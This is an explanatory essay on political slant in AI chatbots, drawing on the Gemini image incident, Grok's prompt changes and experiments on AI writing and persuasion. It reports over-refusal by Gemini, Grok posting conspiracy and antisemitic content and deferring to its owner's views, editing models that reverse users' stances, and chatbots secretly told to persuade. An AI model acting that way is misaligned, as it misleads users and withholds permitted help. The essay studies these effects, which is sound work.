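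Developers and users also have much less freedom to reject the rules in China than in the United States. OpenAI could loosen its own rules by publishing a new version, and an American who dislikes Claude's refusals can switch to Grok. A Chinese company that ignored the Measures could face an order to suspend its service. Its users could not easily switch to a foreign chatbot, because the Measures allow the authorities to block foreign services that do not comply, and China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. US federal purchasing rules, by comparison, apply to companies that want to sell to the government.

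The two systems differ less clearly in openness. The Measures are public and state the ideology they promote more frankly than most company policies do. The public knows the working details, including the prompts a model must decline, mainly through outside reporting. American developers also keep much of their working guidance private.

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law or a government request has shaped an answer, and which country it came from. Models do not reliably disclose this now. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused a request sent from Australia, where those laws do not apply. The Board also warns that a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

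## Hidden instructions: Gemini's images and Grok's explanations

China's Measures are public, but most AI companies keep their system prompts private. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 Verge article copied on techyes, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers that had published theirs. Users rarely learn what such instructions contain unless the answers go visibly wrong, as they did with Google's Gemini in 2024 and xAI's Grok in 2025.

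### Gemini's "range of people"

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that, within three weeks, users were complaining about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to draw white people. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

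Google had tuned the feature to avoid the problems of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and wanted it to work for users all over the world. Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. If the user asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, Gemini was supposed to draw exactly that.

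Google's tuning did not account for scenes that clearly should not show a range of people, so the variety it intended for images of dog walkers also appeared in images of the German army. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google wanted, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them. Raghavan denied that Google had meant Gemini to refuse to generate images of any group.

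Gemini's pictures of Nazi soldiers were inaccurate, and correcting them takes no side in any dispute. Refusing to draw white people while drawing others is uneven refusal. The pictures of football players are closer to viewpoint normalisation, because people disagree about whom a generic picture should show. An image generator has to draw somebody, and one not tuned for variety would follow the mix of people in its training pictures, which isn't neutral either. Google chose a varied default, and users saw the resulting pictures but not the choice behind them.

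Google responded by stopping Gemini from generating images of people, and promised significant improvements and extensive testing before it turned the feature back on. Raghavan did not publish the old rule or a new one. He wrote only of "tuning", which could mean extra training, added instructions or both. Outsiders know the goal and the result, but cannot test whether one more instruction about historical scenes would have prevented the problem.

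### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which people can use in its own app or by tagging @grok on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

xAI gave the same explanation three months later. According to a company statement that The Decoder (2025) reported, somebody made another "unauthorized modification" in the early hours of 14 May. Grok then began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the offending line. Grok told some users that it had been instructed to treat the theory as real, but chatbots often make up answers about themselves.

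These replies attracted attention because they were out of place. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, many readers would have had no reason to suspect it.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies xAI announced. The company would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It would also stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, because whoever made the May change had bypassed the existing review process.

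xAI soon changed Grok's direction deliberately, and the change appeared in the published prompts. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler.

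xAI blamed a set of old instructions rather than the new lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored the old instructions. The fault was in code that ran before the model, and it lasted 16 hours. Dataconomy reported that the old instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post". The second phrase may explain the behaviour, since a reply that matches the tone of an extremist post is likely to sound extremist too. xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

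Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from its published prompt history. The line told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI had promised openness two months earlier. The omission makes its explanation hard to check, because the "politically incorrect" line was only days old and nobody outside the company could rerun the same replies with one set of instructions but not the other.

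Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, showed that a published prompt can be complete without explaining a model's slant. When a user asked for a one-word opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning, although the published prompt contained no instruction to consult him. The Decoder describes similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

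xAI's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. It knew that it was xAI's product, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". In this case, an instruction was the attempted cure for the slant.

The *New York Times* tried to measure how xAI's updates had changed Grok by giving it questions from an ideology survey at different times. According to FlowingData (2025), by 11 July Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder attributes most of the changes to simple edits to the prompt. That is plausible, but a new model was released the same week, so it is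 hard to tell from the dates which update changed which answer.

By 2026, Musk was advertising Grok's politics. Fox News reported that he had shared screenshots of chatbots being asked to answer yes or no to whether Trump is "racist". Grok answered "No", while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not give a one-word reply. Musk called the competitors "weak sauce".

Some of what Grok receives may still be hidden. In October 2026, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University tested Grok 4.7 through its API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. One request carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). These could be political instructions or just technical directions for using the search tools.

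Researchers asked Grok whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told it to give a single name. Grok named a major-party candidate 1,038 times, and 952 of these (92%) were Republicans, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). In a smaller test of 30 races with web search switched off, it refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. The Republican picks therefore seem to depend on what Grok looks up, although the test cannot show whether hidden text influences its choice of searches. Grok's consumer app refused the voting question, so ordinary users would not normally have received these recommendations.

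### What happens when X explains a post

X also builds Grok into its site. Users can press an "Explain this post" button to get background on another user's post, and X has published the prompt behind it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used that prompt to audit the feature in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, alongside separate work on how AI rewriting affects opinion.

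They took posts about abortion from a 2016 research collection in which people had labelled each post's stance. They kept only posts still live on X, allowed one per account, and balanced the two sides, leaving 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They put each post's address into X's prompt and sent it to Grok 4.1 Fast through xAI's API, with web search and X search switched on. They ran every post five times, and each response contained three bullet points, for a total of 1,170 claims.

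GPT-5.4 used 15 labelled examples to classify each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. The audit measured which side a claim helped, not whether it was accurate, so a true statement could count as taking a side. One of the examples labelled as supporting abortion is a statistic that puts the risk of dying in childbirth about 14 times higher than the risk of dying from an abortion.

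Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, but was only slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated runs of the same post, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) of 9 to 38. The gap in opposition was four points, with an interval of 1 to 8.

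To find the cause, the researchers tested the four guidelines for an "excellent response" in X's prompt. They removed one guideline at a time, reran all the posts and compared the results with those from the full prompt. The first guideline, which asks for directly relevant context, made claims more neutral. The fourth, which asks for scientific studies and data, made claims more likely to take a side.

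Only the third line significantly widened both gaps. It instructs Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang, especially popular on the right, for saying what one thinks without caring who objects.) Adding this line to the other three increased pro-life claims and reduced pro-choice and neutral ones. It widened the gap in support by 20 points (interval 11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by five points. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

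The line never mentions abortion. It probably works because the model associates "mainstream narratives" with the pro-choice side, so challenging them means offering pro-life material. On another subject, the same words might have the opposite political effect. If Grok associated the mainstream view with economists' doubts about rent caps, for instance, the instruction could produce more claims in favour of caps.

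### Why removing a line is stronger evidence

The 24-point gap could have several causes. The pro-life posts might have contained more factual claims that a search could back up, or the web might have had more usable material for one side. GPT-5.4 might also have been more likely to label a claim pro-life. Comparing answers to two different groups of posts cannot rule these out.

The removal test largely rules out other explanations, because only one line changed while the posts, the model, the search tools and the judge stayed the same. The pro-life posts may have been easier to support, but they were just as easy to support without the third guideline. Likewise, any hidden text in xAI's API that was present in every run cannot explain why the gap shrank in some of them. Phan and colleagues used the same approach when they compared Claude with and without Anthropic's even-handedness instructions.

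The test does not identify which words in the guideline mattered. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, attribute the imbalance to the instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". But the experiment removed the whole guideline, including the word "based", which may also have contributed. Rerunning the prompt with only that word deleted would be an easy way to check.

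The audit also doesn't show that Grok is neutral on abortion without the line. With 39 posts on each side, it could have missed a modest gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their posts are old and cover a single topic. They recreated the feature instead of pressing the button on X, so how well their results apply to users depends on whether X runs the prompt it publishes. The missing line in July 2025 is a reason not to assume it does.

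Even with these limits, the audit supports a causal claim better than the evidence on the other incidents does. The explanation for Gemini's images depends on Google's own account, because no outsider could remove the tuning and test the model again. The sudden start of Grok's "white genocide" replies and xAI's admission make a prompt change very likely, but nobody outside the company has tested the prompt line itself.

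### Error, side effect or deliberate slant

Removing an instruction shows how it affects the output, but not what its writer intended. xAI said Grok's July 2025 posts happened because old code came back by accident, but someone had written the instructions in that code on purpose.

Gemini's historical images are better described as a side effect of Google's policy of showing a range of people than as a deliberate attempt to rewrite the history of the Second World War. The policy was still a choice, and a critic could dispute it even if every historical exception had worked perfectly.

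The May 2025 change was presumably deliberate, since a mistake is unlikely to make Grok discuss South Africa in unrelated conversations. But xAI disowned it, so it was not company policy in the way that the "politically incorrect" line was. In that case, Musk had announced that he wanted Grok to change, and xAI published the new wording.

The line behind "Explain this post" is harder to classify. Its writer may have wanted Grok to question weak reporting on any subject, without thinking about abortion, and the instruction to "remain objective" fits that reading. Musk's complaints about the media also make a deliberate push to the right plausible, but they are not evidence of what the writer intended. If X keeps the wording now that researchers have published its effect, it will be harder to call the slant an accident.

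Users' expectations matter as well as the company's motives. People who choose Grok for its advertised politics know roughly what to expect, as do users of Gab's Arya. But someone who presses "Explain this post" under a stranger's comment on abortion is asking for background, and the three short bullet points appear with no sign that Grok was instructed to give "based insights".

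## Effects on opinion: rewriting, autocomplete and conversation

Slanted text may not change what people write or believe, because readers may ignore the bullet points under a post or already agree with them. Researchers therefore have to test its effects on people. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who audited X's "Explain this post" button, started with AI tools that edit people's posts before anyone else reads them. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

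### Edits that change the stance

The team gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. In one task the models improved short Twitter posts, and in the other they turned one-sentence arguments into posts. The requests were innocuous ("Make the following post more engaging"), and the system prompt told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

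A set of five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after editing. One wry feminist post's score rose from 0.704 to 0.965 when a Llama model turned it into a proud declaration. In the main analysis, the researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. Even so, Gemma 3 12B shifted the opinions expressed in the texts by a statistically significant amount on every topic in the Twitter set.

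The edits that reversed a text's stance give a better idea of the size of the problem. The table shows how often this happened with two of the models, according to the classifiers. The texts on gun control, nuclear energy and the death penalty come from the drafting task, and the rest are Twitter posts.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
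|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Some reversals were blatant. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder as praise for a strong woman, tagged #ProChoice. Most writers would catch that, but they could easily miss a smaller shift.

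The pattern is only partly left-wing. Wachter and colleagues note that several models favoured gun control and feminism and opposed the death penalty, but also pushed posts away from atheism. Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general tendency to write warmly may explain part of this, because a post attacking feminism can read as support once a model has removed the insults. The classifiers also make mistakes, having correctly sorted about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 82% of those on feminism.

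Models from different companies shifted posts in similar directions, which the researchers think may reflect overlapping training data. They did not trace the shifts to any safety policy, but they found that an operator could control them by putting an ideological viewpoint in Gemma's system prompt. As that viewpoint became more conservative, the edits' tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

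Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal how it edits. The correlation between the opinions models stated and the slant of their edits was only moderate (0.41). On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

That experiment involved no real writers. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new version based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

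About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than the same people writing alone. This differs from shifting opinions towards one side, because a supporter and an opponent of rent caps would both sound more certain than they are, and each would get a slightly false impression of the other.

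Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. The exaggeration fell by more than half when the model wrote several drafts and reward models picked the one likely to distort the stance least. But the share of writers who preferred the AI text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%, so a company would have a commercial reason not to use this method.

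The AI-assisted text was also slightly more persuasive, moving readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed readers' impressions, and undetectable where it had changed them little. Those impressions included clarity and informativeness as well as extremity, so better writing may account for much of the effect.

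### How small shifts could add up

To estimate what happens when many people use the same editing tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion and, in every round, averages it with the opinions in their neighbours' posts:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts

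Here λ is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1, and the average gives more weight to more influential neighbours. The new element is that AI edits the posts before the neighbours read them. In the simplest version, the edit pulls every post part of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral:

opinion after editing = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

The pull gets stronger as m approaches 0. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes opinion.

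A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows why the effect can grow. Suppose everyone gives weight w to other people's posts and 1 − w to their own starting view, and AI editing adds a fixed shift b to every post. Once opinions settle, the average opinion x and the average starting view s must satisfy:

x = (1 − w)s + w(x + b), so x − s = wb / (1 − w)

With w = 0.8 and b = 2 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion eventually moves by 1.6 / 0.2 = 8 points. The first round moves it 1.6 points. People then write their next posts from the shifted position, and the AI adds another 2 points, so the total reaches 2.9 after the second round and 3.9 after the third. If people gave equal weight to their own starting view and to others' posts (w = 0.5), the total would never exceed 2 points.

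The example assumes that AI edits every post, that readers take each one at face value, that everyone is equally open to influence, and that no news or argument from outside pushes back. It also assumes that the edits go on adding two points however far opinion has already moved. The paper's version is more cautious on this last point, because the pull weakens as opinions approach the AI's neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the paper shows that the final shift equals the average one-off shift multiplied by:

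(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.2 (the same as w = 0.8) and edits that close a tenth of the gap to the neutral point (m = 0.9), a one-off shift of 2 points grows to about 5.7 points instead of 8. If people are very stubborn, the final shift can be smaller than the one-off shift.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with shifts estimated from Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. That was the largest result across many settings, and the researchers chose the levels of stubbornness instead of measuring them. The simulations show that amplification is possible, but the paper acknowledges that testing whether it happens would require a study of real users on a real platform.

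### Suggestions that appear while people write

An assistant can also influence the person doing the writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

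Mor Naaman, who co-wrote that study, then worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others at Cornell University on two larger experiments with more than 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, and others received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one answer. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant who typed "In my view" was offered the rest of a sentence calling the death penalty unconstitutional.

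Afterwards, people who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had not. Roughly three-quarters of those who received AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most of them therefore judged a deliberately one-sided assistant to be fair, which is how users experience viewpoint normalisation.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions had more influence than the same arguments presented as a list, so the information in them cannot fully explain the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a separate study of an opinionated assistant, offers a possible mechanism. Its participants shifted from recalling their own ideas to evaluating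 and developing the AI's. Rejected suggestions may therefore still have an effect, because someone who deletes a suggested sentence about the Eighth Amendment has already thought about it.

A disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes, like the one under ChatGPT's text box, did not protect people. However, such a disclaimer warns only about errors, so it doesn't cover accurate arguments for one side.

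These results are for an assistant with a strong, deliberate bias. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman called "bias explicitly built into AI interactions" a "very plausible scenario", and Grok's published instructions partly support that view. An ordinary autocomplete tool would presumably not repeatedly suggest arguments for the same side, so its effect on opinion is likely to be smaller.

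### Chatbots told to take a side

Most experiments on conversation also use models that researchers have deliberately slanted. For *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues created one far-left and one far-right model and had people discuss unfamiliar political topics with them. Participants' decisions moved towards the side of the model they had talked to. They were probably easier to sway because they had few settled opinions on these topics.

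The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested persuasive chatbots on 76,977 British adults. Long conversations containing a lot of information changed opinions most, and extra training for persuasion made models more effective. But the researchers doubted that people would have demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

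Warnings may work better in conversation than they did for autocomplete. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and the warning helped protect them against persuasion. A person in a conversation can see that the model is making a case and can argue back, while an autocomplete suggestion looks more like a convenience.

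### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the doubt that Hackenburg's team had raised. They built a general-purpose chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks.

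One of the three groups used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

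The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% interval for the covert effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could have been zero. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a covert shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Much of the gap comes from how seldom the covert chatbot argued for basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

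Rarity only partly explains the covert argument's smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received the argument more than twice as often, but their opinions shifted no more.

Timing also favours the open conversation, because its participants answered the questions straight afterwards, while some of the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099. The researchers warn against treating that figure as causal, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in this subgroup.

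Participants in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that covertly slanted its chatbot would risk losing customers, and outsiders could look for the slant by sending the chatbot the same questions over time.

These findings are reassuring about one kind of manipulation, in which a chatbot has to steer the conversation to the topic it is promoting. With a slanted default, the user raises the topic. A tenant might ask whether her city should cap rents, for example, and every tenant who asks may get the same framing. The effect on her opinion is probably larger than 1 point, because she chose the subject, but smaller than 21 points, because she would be getting a slanted explanation rather than a sustained attack on her views.

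A smaller test within the same study comes closer to her situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it positively or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the covert effect and half the open one, though the topic was different and the slant was again deliberate.

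The number of people in the tenant's position is also uncertain. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general.

### Models left to their defaults

Safety policies do not usually direct models to persuade users, so the studies most relevant to viewpoint normalisation are those in which the model has no instruction to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this directly with 1,523 Americans. For each of four subjects (gun control, immigration, police and taxes), they used survey questions to identify the most liberal and most conservative models. Participants then discussed a policy proposal with one of these models for three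 minutes and said whether they supported the proposal. The researchers instructed some models to argue for a side and told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

When the models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect. Their estimated influence was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Telling the same models to argue raised their influence by 10.6 points.

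The researchers compared people who had talked to liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning models with people who had talked to a deliberately balanced model or to no model at all, and neither group differed noticeably from them. This check could reveal a slant shared by all the models, which a comparison of only liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning ones could miss. A more likely explanation for the lack of effect is that the unsteered models said little that would persuade anyone. When the same team put real users' political questions to several models, AI judges classed most of the answers as neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

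Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, reached a different result. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential election, they had 695 registered voters discuss his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, over five exchanges. Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts without AI. Nobody told the models to persuade the voters, but all three expressed more support for Biden than for Trump, whoever they were talking to.

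Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the gain relative to the control group was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The study's best-known figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%, is larger, but it counts anyone leaning even slightly towards him as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 points to 51 added a whole vote.

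It is also unclear whether the slant caused the shift. GPT-4 Turbo was the least pro-Biden of the three models but produced the largest gain over the control group. Some Trump supporters reacted against replies that seemed too partisan, while others softened their position after talking to a model they found fair. But among undecided participants, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts towards Biden.

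The two studies may not contradict each other. A 100-point split can register small shifts that a choice between "support" and "oppose" cannot, and discussing two candidates may invite more favouritism than discussing one policy. The models in Potter and colleagues' study are also much older than most of those in the other study. Together with the writing experiments by Röttger and colleagues, which also used ordinary models, the two studies suggest that models' default behaviour can change opinions by a point or two in some settings and not measurably in others. The double-digit effects come from models instructed to argue.

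Even the studies of ordinary models cannot show how much safety policy contributes to changes in users' opinions, because none of them varied the policy. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of users a model with its usual policy instructions and another group the same model without them, letting both groups ask about a topic such as rent caps, and comparing their opinions a few weeks later.

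## Company tests of neutrality: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how a politically neutral chatbot should behave and published a test of how closely their models match that description. Both tests appeared in autumn 2025, when the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). An executive order had already required companies that do business with the government to provide unbiased chatbots, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to publish good results.

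### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI revised its rules for models, the *Model Spec* (2025), in February 2025 to embrace "intellectual freedom". The October 2025 edition has a section called "Seek the truth together", which forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Steering includes manipulation, selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The rule therefore covers at least two forms of viewpoint normalisation, omission and refusal.

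The model should also take an objective point of view by default. On factual questions, it should follow the evidence. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance. If asked whether genocide is justified, it should say plainly that genocide is wrong. On topics with several serious positions, it should give the best argument for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict. If most voters supported rent caps and most economists opposed them, the space each side should get would depend on which standard counted for more.

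Users and developers can override the default, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model can give it a political slant. The model may keep that company's instructions private, but unless the company has explicitly marked them as confidential, the model must not apply them in a way that misleads the user. In the December 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to be open with ChatGPT's users about significant changes made through system messages or because of local laws. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it.

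Anthropic's standard is even-handedness, which it defines as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test.

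Anthropic trains for this by writing character traits in Claude's voice and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. Under one trait, Claude aims to answer so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under another, it respects "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Under a third, it does not see it as its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A philosophy teacher might think a good conversation should do exactly that, so even a trait meant to keep Claude neutral involves a choice.

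The system prompt on Claude's website repeats the list of desired behaviours. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company still uses both methods and that the principle is now in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's main statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Programmers who use the model directly do not have to follow the standard and can configure Claude to express their own views.

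### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested for bias with open-ended questions instead of a multiple-choice quiz. The company chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. It wrote about 500 questions in total, five on each topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side.

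On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question includes a condemnation of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The milder questions also contain assumptions. The conservative one is about the costs of "an open US border", which presupposes that the border is open. The liberal one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants arriving from the south, though many conservatives would say they don't oppose them.

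The test looks for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: it repeats and amplifies the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: it stresses one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one.
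- Political refusals: it declines a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show the objectivity it wanted. It used them to develop the scoring rules and to check the grader, another AI model called GPT-5 thinking. The grader gave each answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased).

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI gives "worst-case" scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% cut would be a drop of 0.03 to 0.04 on the scale. This does not mean that 30% fewer answers were biased. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so some of any model's score must come from the strictness of the rules, and the part that developers can change may have fallen by more than 30%.

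Refusals and dismissive answers were rare. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, mostly in response to charged questions. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. They may agree more readily with liberal users, or OpenAI's liberal questions may have been more provocative. Having people rate the questions for emotional force, without knowing which side each represented, would help to separate the two explanations.

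Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and is really trying to stop certain behaviours, such as amplifying a user's political language. The five categories are a working definition, but an unusual one, because a chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would be marked as biased despite having no overall lean. A lower score can therefore reflect less flattery, less slant or both.

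### What "less than 0.01%" depends on

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That percentage includes responses to non-political questions, and most people ask about code, recipes or homework. The table shows what 100 biased answers in a million (0.01%) would mean for different amounts of political conversation.

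| Political answers per million | Share of political answers that are biased |
|---|---|
| 57,500 (5.75%) | 0.17% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 2% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 10% |

The first two rows use the shares of Claude conversations mentioned earlier, for politics and social issues in general and for elections alone. ChatGPT's shares may differ. The estimate is an upper limit, so the true rates could be lower than those in the table. Still, a tenant asking about rent caps needs the rate for political answers. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

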